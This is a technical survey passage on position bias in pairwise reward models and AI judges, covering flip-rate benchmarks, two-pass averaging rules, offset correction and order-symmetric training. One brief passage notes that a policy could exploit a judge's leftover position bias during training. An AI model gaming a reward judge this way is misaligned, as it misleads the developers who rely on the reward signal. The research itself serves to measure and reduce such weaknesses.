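| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8 | 25.2 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.7 | 26.5 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.2 | 23.1 | 19.2 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 22.6 | 30.3 | 24.0 |
| Selene-1-70B | 44.4 | 5.6 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 35.2 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 40.8 |
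| RISE-Judge-7B | 32.0 | 1.2 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 9.4 | 85.5 | 0.4 | 4.7 |

Selene, CompassJudger and RISE-Judge are judges trained on preference data. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models are general assistants following a prompt, and DeepSeek-Prover was trained to write proofs, not to judge them.

On most pairs, DeepSeek-Prover was right only when the correct proof came first. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, with an accuracy of 85.0% when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second, but its verdict still changed on 35.1% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's two accuracies differed by only 3.9 points, but its verdict changed on 42.3% of pairs. Its changes went in both directions about equally often, so they had little net effect on the difference between the two accuracies.

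Most of the models in the benchmark's position test did better when the correct proof came first, but GPT-4o, Selene and RISE-Judge did better when it came second. As with multiple-choice letters, the swap alone cannot show whether a model favours a position or the label attached to it.

### Consistency without accuracy

The three trained judges in the table changed their verdicts on 22% to 28% of pairs, compared with 35% to 53% for the general assistants, but they were not more accurate. Selene changed its verdict on 21.6% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.5 on 35.1%, yet Opus was right in both orders far more often. In many of the pairs where the trained judges kept the same verdict, they were wrong in both orders.

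Qwen2.5-Math-7B is still the extreme case, with 98.4% agreement and 0% accuracy. *FormalRewardBench* attributes this to the model consistently choosing the wrong proof. If that were so, reversing its verdicts would produce a judge that is right in both orders on 98.4% of pairs, far better than Claude Opus 4.5. It seems more likely that the model often failed to give a readable verdict and that the scoring counted these failures as wrong answers. The benchmark's description gives no rule for unreadable answers.

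*ConsistRM* presents a training method designed to make generative reward models more consistent, and reports gains of 1.4 to 5.3 points on RewardBench and JudgeBench. Its consistency score requires a model to give the right verdict in both orders.

More accurate models are sometimes also more consistent. In the audio comparisons of *ParaPairAudioBench*, the models ranked in the same order on accuracy, consistency and the share of verdicts that were both consistent and correct, with Gemini 2.5 Flash first and SpeechJudge last. SpeechJudge's developers had trained it mainly to judge how natural speech sounds overall, whereas the benchmark tests judgments about specific attributes of a voice. A model that cannot detect the relevant difference has little besides position on which to base its verdict, which would explain why SpeechJudge did badly on both accuracy and consistency.

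### Tests on images, video and audio

Models that compare images or videos also change their verdicts after a swap. Tests of these models are weaker evidence about text models, since an image or a video takes up the input differently, but some of them are more informative about what changes the flip rate.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* tested three general vision-language models as judges of generated images, using the test set of HPDv3, a large collection of human preferences. None was trained as a reward model for this test. The researchers ran each pair in the benchmark's order and then in reverse.

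| Judge | Original order | Reversed order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 |

A developer who tested only the original order would measure 91.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its average over both orders is 76.6%. The gap is nearly as large for the strongest model as for the weakest, so greater general ability did not remove the bias here.

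Giving the judges written criteria generated in advance by a language model narrowed the gaps by only 2.4 to 4.4 points. Adding examples of human preferences with reasons reduced the gaps to between 8.9 and 10.3 points. Average accuracy also rose, from 67.2% to 85.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The examples came from the training portion of the same benchmark, so they probably taught the judges what its annotators liked. The smaller gaps don't prove that the order part shrank, because a judge that is better at telling two images apart has a larger content part, and an unchanged order part can then flip fewer pairs.

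The video results in *AesRM* fit the same explanation. The paper trains two versions of a reward model to judge how good videos look, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first, and compares both with UniRM.

| Model | Flip rate on AesVideo-Bench | Flip rate on GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| UniRM | 29.9% | 10.4% |
| AesRM-Base, direct answer | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| AesRM-CoT, with reasoning | 21.1% | 10.8% |

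Both new models flipped much less often than UniRM on AesVideo-Bench, which comes from the same collection of expert judgements as the new models' training data. They had no advantage on GenAI-Bench, which contains general human preferences. According to the accompanying text, the new models' flip rates were below 20% throughout, but the version with reasoning flipped on 21.1% of the AesVideo-Bench pairs.

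Writing out the reasoning made the verdicts slightly more accurate on AesVideo-Bench (69.4% against 68.9%) but less consistent. An early training stage that taught the model basic concepts such as exposure and shot composition lowered the bias by about 6 points. That stage used single images and no comparisons, so it could not have taught the model to treat both positions alike. The drop is again more likely due to a larger content part.

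Audio models differ in the direction of their bias. SpeechJudge favoured the second clip, but Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first on all five attributes that *ParaPairAudioBench* tests.

### Close pairs

The idea that flips concentrate on pairs of similar quality goes back to a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues, who tested 12 language models as prompted judges on 22 tasks. They collected more than 100,000 verdicts on answers from around 40 models. The judges became more consistent as the quality gap between the two answers grew, while the lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt had little effect. These judges are several generations old, but the pattern follows from the condition |o| > |c| and should hold for any model whose order part doesn't shrink on close pairs.

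Shi and colleagues' flip counts are not directly comparable with those from forced choices. On MT-Bench, one of the two benchmarks, they also let the judges declare a tie, and they counted a change from "the first is better" to "tie" as inconsistent.

They also proposed a measure of direction, because the existing ones had flaws. Looking only at the inconsistent pairs, for example, makes a judge with a single flip in 100 pairs appear 100% biased. If p is the number of flips in favour of the first place and r the number in favour of the second, their measure before rescaling is

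r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p) = r − p

It simplifies to the difference between the two counts. When choices are forced, this difference divided by the number of pairs equals the back accuracy minus the front accuracy.

RRM-7B, a trained reward model, offers more recent evidence on close pairs. Its accuracy differed between the two orders by 46.2 points on PPE-IFEval but only 8.2 points on RewardBench's ordinary chat. Its average accuracy over both orders was 52.7% on PPE-IFEval and 78.0% in chat, but flips alone pull that average towards 50%. If the differences between orders capture every flip, RRM-7B was right on 55% of the pairs that did not flip on PPE-IFEval and 81% of those in chat. The model depended most on order where it could barely tell good responses from bad ones. Whether a pair is close depends on the model's ability as well as the responses, so a strict test with unambiguous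 right answers can still be full of close pairs for a weak model.

### Separating position from chance

Part of what looks like position bias in generative models is sampling noise. *FormalRewardBench* ran its models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the answers. A rough check of its figures for two Claude models shows almost no relation between judging a pair correctly in one order and judging it correctly in the other. If the two were independent, Claude Opus 4.5 would be right in both orders on 0.850 × 0.697, or 59.2%, of pairs. The actual figure is 59.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the expected figure is 45.3% and the actual one is 45.7%.

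This is surprising, because a model should tend to get the easier pairs right in both orders. The trained judges did. CompassJudger-14B was right in both orders on 35.2% of pairs, compared with the 21.6% expected if its verdicts were unrelated. The Claude results could come from sampling noise, or from an order effect that varies a lot between pairs. Repeating the original order, as Shi and colleagues did, would distinguish between these explanations, but many studies have skipped this step. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language-model judges' reliability, points out that several influential papers on judge bias never measured the variation between runs.

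A model's position bias can vary widely between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which prompted language models chose between a text written by a person and one written by a language model. In two runs on the same day with the same film summaries, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. These rates suggest a strong preference for the second position in one run and almost none in the other. A flip rate measured in a single run of such a model could therefore be far from the rate in the next run.

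Across the 27 runs in the reanalysis, judges chose the first option between 11% and 92% of the time. Position decided the verdict on 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. The judges include old models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

### From flip rates to effects in use

The same reanalysis shows why a flip rate doesn't determine how much harm a bias does. It mainly tested whether models prefer their own writing to that of other models. Excluding every item decided by position changed individual results by 14.5 percentage points on average, and in one case by 42.4, but barely changed the overall result. The estimated preference for a model's own text was −2.6 points with all the verdicts and −2.5 points without those items. Position decided about the same share of items whether or not a model was judging its own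 text (42% and 41%), so its effect cancelled out in the comparison.

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) examines a judge of generated images that saw each pair in only one order and chose the first image 62.5% of the time. It did much worse than a version that used both orders at selecting the best of eight images, but only a few points worse as a training signal for an image generator. The researchers consider position bias a plausible cause of both differences but did not demonstrate it.

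A model's flip rate on a benchmark may not match its flip rate in use. UniRM flipped almost three times as often on one video benchmark as on the other. In policy training, a preference model often compares responses from a single policy to the same prompt. These responses are likely to be closer in quality than the pairs in a benchmark built to have clear winners, so the flip rate may be higher than the published one.

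## Averaging over both orders

The simplest remedy for position bias is to score every pair twice, once in each order, and combine the results. This needs no retraining, and the combined verdict is order-symmetric whatever the model's weights, because swapping the responses only swaps the two passes. However, scoring twice doubles the inference compute and does not always make the verdicts more accurate.

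### Four rules for combining two passes

Write p(A,B) for the probability that the first response is better when A comes first, and p(B,A) for the probability that the first response is better when B comes first. There are four simple ways to combine them:

- Log-odds averaging computes ½[s(A,B) − s(B,A)], which is the content part c, and gives A the probability σ(c).
- Probability averaging gives A the probability ½[p(A,B) + 1 − p(B,A)].
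- The comparison rule picks A if p(A,B) − p(B,A) is positive and B if it is negative.
- The agreement rule picks a response only if it wins in both orders, and otherwise declares a tie.

Log-odds averaging, probability averaging and the comparison rule always give the same winner, which is A when c > 0 and B when c < 0. Since σ is increasing, p(A,B) > p(B,A) exactly when s(A,B) > s(B,A), that is, when c > 0. The averaged probability equals ½ + ½[p(A,B) − p(B,A)], so it exceeds ½ under the same condition.

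Under the agreement rule, A wins only if o + c > 0 and o − c < 0, which together mean c > |o|. Likewise, B wins only if c < −|o|. Apart from exact ties, the remaining pairs have |o| > |c|, the condition for a flip, so the rule gives a tie for every flipped pair and no others. When it gives a winner, the other rules give the same one.

The hypothetical pair from earlier had s(A,B) = 1.5 and s(B,A) = 0.5. Log-odds averaging gives A a probability of 0.622, and probability averaging gives it 0.598. The comparison rule also picks A, because p(A,B) is 0.818 and p(B,A) is 0.622. The value 0.622 appears twice only because c happens to equal s(B,A) here. The agreement rule gives a tie, since the first response won in both orders.

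### Confidence in the combined verdict

Averaging the probabilities from both orders moves the result closer to 50% as the order part, *o*, grows. On close pairs, it multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − tanh²(*o*/2), which is 0.79 when *o* is 1 and 0.42 when *o* is 2. *OSCAR* derives this effect for language-model judges, where averaging removes the preference for a position but the averaged verdicts still understate how strongly the judge responds to quality.

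The shrinkage also distorts rankings, as Cai and colleagues point out. Suppose the content part is 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 2 for A against C, and the order part is 2 on every pair. Averaging the probabilities gives log-odds of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05. The first two no longer add up to the third, so no set of scalar scores can reproduce all three. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the content values of 1, 1 and 2.

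In other uses the shrinkage is helpful. If the two scores were 4.0 and 3.0, the content part would still be 0.5 and log-odds averaging would still give 0.622, even though position strongly determined both verdicts. Probability averaging gives 0.515. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for flagging pairs on which a judge is unreliable, averages the probabilities and uses the entropy of the result to measure uncertainty. High entropy can mean either that both passes were undecided or that two confident passes contradicted each other. The order part would distinguish these cases, but it can't be recovered from the average.

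Xu and colleagues use probability averaging in Pairwise-RL, their system for training a policy with a joint model, for two reasons. First, a response compared with an identical copy gets exactly 0.5, because both passes have the same input and the average of p and 1 − p is always 0.5. Second, they expect the average to vary less than a single pass, just as an ensemble varies less than a single model. Their model answers "yes" or "no", and averaging cancels a preference for either word as well as a preference for either position, so there is no need to find out which one caused the bias.

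Log-odds averaging needs a model that outputs probabilities. If a generative reward model only writes a verdict, a developer can estimate the probabilities by sampling repeatedly, but the estimated log-odds are infinite if every sample favours A. Probability averaging and the agreement rule still work in that case.

### Why averaging lowers the log loss

Suppose people prefer A, and write ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) for the training loss. The model's loss is ℓ(c + o) when A comes first and ℓ(c − o) when B does. The function ℓ is convex, so its average at two points is never less than its value at their midpoint:

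½[ℓ(c + o) + ℓ(c − o)] ≥ ℓ(c)

The right-hand side is the loss after averaging the log-odds, and the two sides are equal only if o is zero. Averaging probabilities cannot raise the loss either, because −log is also convex.

In the running example, the two passes have losses of 0.201 and 0.974, with a mean of 0.588. Averaging the log-odds reduces the loss to 0.474, and averaging the probabilities reduces it to 0.515. If people preferred B instead, the mean would be 1.088, and the loss would be 0.974 with log-odds averaging and 0.910 with probability averaging. Probability averaging has a lower loss when the content part is wrong because its prediction is less confident.

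The guarantee applies to the mean over both orders. On a test that always puts the better response first, a single pass in the running example would have a loss of only 0.201, and averaging would appear to hurt performance.

Nor does a lower log loss show that the model judges well. The exact saving from log-odds averaging is

½ log[(cosh c + cosh o) / (cosh c + 1)], where cosh z = ½(e^z + e^(−z))

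This reduction is 0.114 in the example, whichever response people preferred, because the formula contains no labels. It would be just as large for a model whose content part was wrong on every pair.

### When averaging makes verdicts more accurate

Accuracy depends on the labels. Compare the averaged verdict with a single pass in random order. If a pair doesn't flip, the single pass and the average name the same winner, so averaging changes nothing. If it does flip, one order gives the right answer and the other the wrong one, so a single pass is right half the time, while the average is right whenever the content part is. Therefore

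accuracy gain = f × (a − ½)

where f is the flip rate and a is the accuracy of the content part on the flipped pairs. Averaging helps only if a is above one half, and the gain can never exceed half the flip rate. It could lower accuracy on a test full of attractive but wrong responses, if the content part favoured them on most of the flipped pairs.

Flipped pairs are those on which the content part is small compared with the order part, so a is likely to be lower than the model's overall accuracy. Kirin's evaluator gained 7.6 points from averaging at the second training pass, when about 76% of pairs flipped, which makes a about 60%. By the fourth pass, the order offset had almost vanished and the gain was only 0.2 points. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports a similar figure for multiple-choice tests. Combining an ordering with its reversal settled most of the flips, but settled about two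 in five of them on a wrong option. This is not quite the same quantity, because the tests had four options, but it suggests that the content part is often only a little better than chance when the order changes the answer.

The results in Pairwise-RL can be used to test averaging on a joint model, which Xu and colleagues built from one of their smaller base models and trained on 261,760 human comparisons. The mean and the gain in the table are calculated from their published accuracies.

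| Test set | Front accuracy | Back accuracy | Mean of the two | Both-order averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.35% | 69.5% | 1.15 |
| Out of domain | 74.4% | 70.5% | 72.45% | 74.4% | 1.95 |
| RewardBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 89.85% | 91.0% | 1.15 |

Xu and colleagues write that averaging over both orders consistently gives higher accuracy than either order alone, but out of domain it only equals front accuracy, which is measured with the better response first. A developer cannot choose that order for a single pass without already knowing which response is better. Averaging should therefore be compared with the mean of the two single-order accuracies, which it beats on all three test sets.

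The model has position bias on the in-domain set, even though its front and back accuracy differ by only 0.1 points. A gain of 1.15 points from averaging requires its preference to flip with the order on at least 2.3% of the pairs, and on about 11% if the content part is right on 60% of them. Because front and back accuracy are nearly equal, these flips must go in both directions about equally often.

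The gains are small enough that sampling error matters. For n test pairs, the standard error of the gain is about ½√(f/n), or 0.5 points for 1,000 pairs with a flip rate of 10%. The model was also trained on both orders of each pair, which probably left less bias for averaging to remove. Even so, averaging increased the joint model's out-of-domain lead over a scalar reward model, which scored 70.9%, from 1.55 points for the mean of the two single passes to 3.5 points.

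Some papers use "average" for the mean of the accuracies in the two orders. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* does this, so its averages give the expected accuracy of a single pass in random order. A verdict that combines both orders could be more or less accurate.

### Ties and counted votes

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) used the agreement rule in early work on ranking with language models. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, they queried a model twice for each pair of documents, once in each order. A document earned one point if it won both times, and each document earned half a point if the two results differed.

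If a tie earns half credit, the agreement rule has the same expected accuracy as a single pass in random order, because a single pass is also right on half of the pairs whose verdict changes with the order. The rule also helps identify which verdicts to trust. In *FormalRewardBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 77% of single passes on average. Under the agreement rule, it would have named a winner on 65% of the pairs and been right on 92% of those.

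Declaring ties can also give cleaner training data. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, asked language models which of two student essays was better and trained a small network on 5,000 such comparisons to score each essay. They trained with and without the agreement rule and measured how well the scores matched those of human graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The table gives their results on TOEFL11, a collection of essays by English learners.

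| Model | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Kappa without the rule | Kappa with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |

The two models that changed their verdicts most gained the most, but both GPT models became slightly worse. On a second collection, no model's kappa changed by more than 0.009. The rule uses two calls per pair, and Shibata and Miyamura found in a separate test that accuracy rises with the number of comparisons. Using the extra calls to compare new pairs might therefore have helped as much.

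Declaring ties discards the content part on every flipped pair. Counting wins over both orders does too, since each response in a flipped pair gets one win. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, give the extreme case of a model that always picks the first response. Counting its wins over both orders makes all responses look equally good, even if the probabilities behind its verdicts differ.

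### The cost of a second pass

Comparing every pair in both orders takes many model calls when there are many responses to rank. Qin and colleagues reranked 100 documents per query, which would take 9,900 calls this way. Their sliding-window method needs at most 1,980. It makes ten passes through the list, compares only neighbouring documents and swaps them when the model ranks the lower one higher. With the 20-billion-parameter model Flan-UL2, it ranked about as well as the full comparison, scoring 72.65 against 72.42 on a standard 100-point ranking measure in one test and 70.46 against 70.68 in another.

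With a causal mask, the vectors of the prompt and the first response don't depend on what follows, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them for every comparison that begins with the same prompt and response.

When the aim is to rank responses rather than decide one pair, judging every pair in both orders may not be the best use of model calls. If a response comes first in about half of its comparisons, a constant advantage for the first position roughly cancels out across its opponents. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) ranked stories by coherence in two ways that used the same number of calls. One judged each pair in both orders, and the other judged more pairs in one order and corrected for the average position bias. The two did about equally well, though one order was often better with few comparisons and both orders were sometimes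 slightly better with more.

### Subtracting one offset

Correcting for average bias takes little compute because it needs only one number for the whole dataset and, if the order effect is the same for every pair, only one pass per pair.

Liusie, Manakul and Gales estimate this number without human labels. They replace each probability p with αp / (αp + 1 − p), which adds log α to the score, and choose α so that each position wins half the time. This is equivalent to moving the decision threshold away from 50%. If the order part is constant and the better response is equally likely to be in either position, the scores are symmetric around the order offset, so their median is the right value to subtract. If the better response comes first more often in the sample, the correction also removes some real differences in quality.

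They tested the method on machine-written summaries with human ratings. The smaller of two FlanT5 models chose the first summary in 37% to 47% of comparisons, depending on the prompt and the quality it was judging. The larger model was far more biased, choosing the first in 13% to 26%. Both models judged every pair in both orders, and the table gives the accuracy of the individual verdicts.

| Quality judged | FlanT5-3B before | FlanT5-3B after | FlanT5-11B before | FlanT5-11B after |
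|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 68.6% | 69.8% | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| Consistency | 82.0% | 82.1% | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| Fluency | 68.2% | 68.8% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Relevance | 67.2% | 67.8% | 63.3% | 67.4% |

The larger, more biased model gained 4.1 to 6.4 points, and the smaller one gained at most 1.2. Position bias had hidden some of the larger model's ability, though it remained less accurate than the smaller one. The correction also raised the larger model's average rank correlation with human ratings over several tasks from 44.7 to 48.5 (100 is perfect), even though its rankings already counted wins over both orders. These models are several generations old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model with a large and nearly constant order part.

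Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues use the mean probability of choosing the first response to estimate the offset. This probability was 0.78 for Llama2-7B (log-odds of 1.27) and 0.51 for Mistral-7B (log-odds of 0.04). The correction helped Llama2-7B a great deal and made little difference to Mistral-7B. The log-odds of the mean probability only approximates the offset, and the approximation can be poor when the scores are spread out. For example, if the true offset is 2 and the content parts are split evenly between 3 and −3, half the scores are 5 and half are −1. The mean probability is then 0.63, which gives an estimated offset of 0.54. The median or mean of the scores would give 2.

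### Why one offset is not always enough

Write a pair's order part as b + d, where b is the order offset and d is the pair's deviation from it. Subtracting b leaves d in place, and the pair still flips whenever |d| exceeds |c|. If the content parts and the deviations follow independent bell curves centred on zero, the remaining flip rate is

(2/π) × arctan(spread of d / spread of c)

This is 50% when the two spreads are equal. For Kirin's evaluator, whose order part barely varied, it is about 12%, so subtracting a single constant would have removed most of the 76% of flips.

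Other models vary much more. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, tested three unnamed language models on document ranking and on four sets of human preference pairs. On one preference set, a model was consistent on 37.1% of pairs, favoured the first place on 30.3% and the second on 32.6%. The two preferences nearly cancel, so the best single offset is probably close to zero, and subtracting it would leave most of the flips. Another model favoured the first place on 65.0% of the pairs in a different set and the second on only 3.7%. A single offset would probably help there, although the size of the bias could still vary.

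Scoring both orders avoids this problem because it measures the order effect separately for each pair. Subtracting the mean order effect takes less compute. A developer can check whether this correction is good enough by running a swap test on a sample, applying the correction, and counting how many preferences still flip when the order is swapped.

### Repeating only the undecided pairs

Models that write out their verdicts add sampling noise to the order effect, so researchers often query the model many times in both orders and take a majority vote. Vardasbi and colleagues used 24 calls per pair, 12 in each order, as their reference and found that accuracy stopped improving beyond that.

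Most pairs need far fewer than 24 calls. For all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, at least one order gave the same verdict in all 12 repetitions. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the verdict is stable when the response the model prefers is in the position it prefers, and may vary in the opposite order, where the two preferences conflict. Their method therefore queries both orders once, stops if the verdicts agree, and otherwise repeats until the tie breaks or it reaches the 24-call limit.

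The first round in which both orders agree settles the verdict. Suppose each call independently picks the first response with probability σ(c + o) when A comes first and σ(o − c) when B does. In any round, the odds that both calls pick A rather than both picking B are

[σ(c + o) × σ(c − o)] / [σ(−c − o) × σ(o − c)] = e^(2c)

The order part cancels, so it doesn't affect which option wins, but it does affect how many calls the process takes. With c = 1 and o = 3, A wins 88% of decisive rounds, but only 13% of rounds are decisive, so without a limit the process takes 15 calls on average. If the model outputs probabilities, repeated rounds are unnecessary, because averaging the log-odds from both orders gives c in two passes.

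In the experiments, stopping early matched the accuracy of the 24-call vote with an average of 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair, or 81% fewer calls overall. Both-order scoring with one call in each order used fewer calls still but was clearly less accurate. A second version of early stopping prompts the model for a confidence level and stops sooner on pairs that look like lasting ties. It was slightly less accurate and averaged 2.4 to 4.7 calls per pair, or 87% fewer overall. But this version has to be calibrated on a tenth of the pairs with 24 calls each, which alone would raise the average to at least 4.2. The published averages below 4.2 therefore seem to leave out the calibration calls.

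### Less bias without more agreement

Even if averaging removes position bias completely, it doesn't change the part of the preference that depends on content. If a model prefers responses because they are long or confident, it does so in both orders, and averaging keeps that preference.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much removing position bias improves agreement with people for a related kind of judge. These judges are language models that read one response and choose a score from a written list, such as five descriptions numbered 1 to 5. The models chose a description more or less often depending on its place in the list. When every score appeared equally often in each place, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time on a set of summaries and the first only 11.5%. An unbiased judge would choose each 20% of the time.

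The researchers had six models judge each item ten times under each of three schemes: ten orderings that put each score in each place twice, ten random orderings, and one fixed ordering repeated ten times. They compared the average scores with human ratings on two datasets. Averages from the balanced orderings agreed with human ratings detectably better than those from the fixed ordering in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were mainly among strongly biased judges. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human ratings rose by 0.083 on the summaries, while that of the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rose by 0.018. For Qwen3.5-9B on a set of stories, the estimated change was −0.009, with an interval from −0.047 to 0.029.

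Exact balance added little, as the balanced and random orderings were statistically indistinguishable in 10 of the 12 combinations. For the models that benefited, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten. Some of that improvement may come from averaging over different inputs in general. If the models ran at temperature 0, the study's default, repeating one fixed prompt would return nearly the same answer each time, so averaging those answers would remove very little noise.

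This fits the formula for pairs, where averaging gains nothing if the flip rate is low or the content part is no better than chance. But a correlation over a whole dataset can also miss changes that matter for individual decisions. In the same study, reordering the score descriptions changed which candidate response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts, even where the average correlation with human ratings hardly changed.

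## Training on shuffled and swapped pairs

Averaging over both orders doubles the compute needed for each comparison. If training could reduce the effect of order enough, a single pass would suffice. Developers have tried shuffling the responses in each training pair, showing every pair in both orders, and penalising or rewarding a model according to whether its two verdicts match. None of these methods guarantees order symmetry, so the evidence for each is experimental, and few of the experiments change only how order is treated.

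### Random ordering

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the two candidates in every training pair for PairRanker, the ranker in *LLM-BLENDER*. They expected the position embeddings to make the two orders disagree, and shuffled "so that the model learns to be consistent with itself". At inference, PairRanker still scores candidates in both orders and ranks them by the differences between the scores. Even its fastest version, which goes through the list once and keeps the better candidate each time, uses both orders. It takes 20 passes to find the best of 11 responses, while comparing every pair takes 110. The older rankers that Jiang and colleagues describe as baselines score each candidate separately, so comparing PairRanker with them cannot isolate the effect of shuffling.

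Dong and colleagues relied more heavily on shuffling. They randomised the order of the responses when they formatted their data, because they worried that the model would favour whichever response had the label A. They trained for one pass, so the model saw each pair in only one order. Their formula for the final probability also uses only one order. Their baseline was a scalar reward model, which differs from the joint model in much more than the order of its training data.

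Shuffling is better than always putting the winner first, which rewards the model for an ever larger order part. It is less clear how much bias shuffling leaves. Zhang and colleagues later judged the output of such models "still highly asymmetric", but their paper proposes a rival architecture. Kirin's evaluator, also trained with random ordering, had a large order offset after two passes and almost none after four, so the remaining bias may depend on when training stops.

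Whether a model trains on both orders of a pair can depend on when the developer draws the random order. If the developer draws a new order for each pass over the data, a pair has only a 1 in 16 chance of keeping the same order through five passes. If the developer draws the order once, during formatting, each pair keeps it however long training runs.

### Both orders in one batch

Swap augmentation includes each training pair in both orders. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, give a loss that covers both. If w is the winner, l is the loser, and p(w,l) is the model's probability for the first response when w comes first, the loss on a pair is

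−½ log p(w,l) − ½ log[1 − p(l,w)]

This is the two-order loss given earlier, written with probabilities instead of scores. Tang and colleagues describe it as randomising the order, and it does equal the average loss when a coin flip decides the order of each pair. But random ordering computes only one of the two terms for each pair, whereas swap augmentation computes both, so the two methods differ in how noisy each training step is.

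To see the difference, take a pair whose order part is currently zero. If ∇c and ∇o are the gradients of the content and order parts with respect to the network's weights, the gradient of the loss is

−σ(−c) × (∇c + ∇o) when the winner comes first

−σ(−c) × (∇c − ∇o) when the winner comes second

Both orders of a pair push the content part in the right direction, but they push the order part in opposite directions. If a coin flip picks the order, each pair pushes the order part up or down at random, and these pushes cancel over a long run but not within a batch. For 128 pairs on which the model is undecided, the average push on a shared order offset is typically about 0.04 (0.5/√128) in either direction. If the batch contains both orders of each pair, the average push is exactly zero. When the order part is not zero, the two pushes don't fully cancel, and the remainder always shrinks the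 order part.

The cancellation works only if both copies are in the same batch. If the second copy comes thousands of steps later, the dataset as a whole is balanced, but individual batches are as uneven as they would be with random ordering. Swapping also removes the chance imbalances that random ordering leaves in rare topics and formats.

The second copy of a pair adds almost no new information about which response is better. When the order part is zero, both copies update the content part identically. A batch with room for 128 inputs can hold 128 different pairs in random order or 64 pairs in both orders. With 64 pairs, the update to the content part is about 1.4 times as noisy. Swap augmentation is therefore most useful when labelled pairs are scarce. A developer with more pairs than they have compute to process might do better with random ordering and a swap test.

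Tang and colleagues found that some position bias remained after training. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human raters and trained 770-million-parameter models on its judgments until validation accuracy levelled off. A policy trained on the smaller models' judgments could easily exploit the remaining bias, so the researchers scored each pair in both orders and used the comparison rule. Models of both sizes belong to the T5 family, whose standard encoder has no causal mask, so causal masking is probably not the cause of the bias.

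The stopping rule might be a factor. In Kirin's experiment, order-independent accuracy had almost levelled off by the second pass, when the order offset was largest. Tang and colleagues were studying policy training and varied model size but not the treatment of order, so their results cannot show how much the second term helped.

### The consistency penalty

Xu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, put both orders in the same batch for Pairwise-RL and added a consistency penalty, a loss term that grows when the two orders disagree. The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy over N training examples:

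L_ce = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct answer)

The second part compares the probability of "yes" in one order with the probability of "no" in the other. Both express a preference for the same response, so they should be equal:

L_pos = (1/N) Σ [p(yes | A first) − p(no | B first)]²

The total loss is L_ce + 0.1 × L_pos. With a batch size of 128, the 261,760 human-labelled pairs make exactly 2,045 batches if each pair counts once.

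For a pair with content part c and order part o, the penalty is [σ(c + o) − σ(c − o)]², provided that "yes" and "no" share all the probability. Cross-entropy over both orders already discourages an order part, and the penalty adds little at a weight of 0.1. When the order part is small, the penalty contributes 0.8 × P(1 − P) times as much as cross-entropy, where P = σ(c). This is 20% on an evenly matched pair and 7% on a pair where the model is 90% sure. If the formula is a fair guide, most of the pressure towards symmetry in Pairwise-RL came from the swapping.

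Xu and colleagues describe the weight as a trade-off between accuracy and consistency, and kept it small to "preserve some difference between different response positions". They do not explain why the difference is worth preserving. One possible reason is that they expect an ensemble effect from averaging the two passes at inference, and there would be none if both passes always gave the same answer.

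No ablation isolates the effect of the penalty or the swapping. The preference model's baseline is a scalar reward model, and the paper's other ablations concern the reference responses used in policy training. The accuracies in the previous section could therefore come from reading both responses together as much as from any measure against position bias. The gains from averaging show that some position bias remained.

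### Rewarding verdicts that are right in both orders

Developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several judgements of the same pair, a rule assigns each a reward, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares each judgement's reward with the average for its group. If every judgement in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

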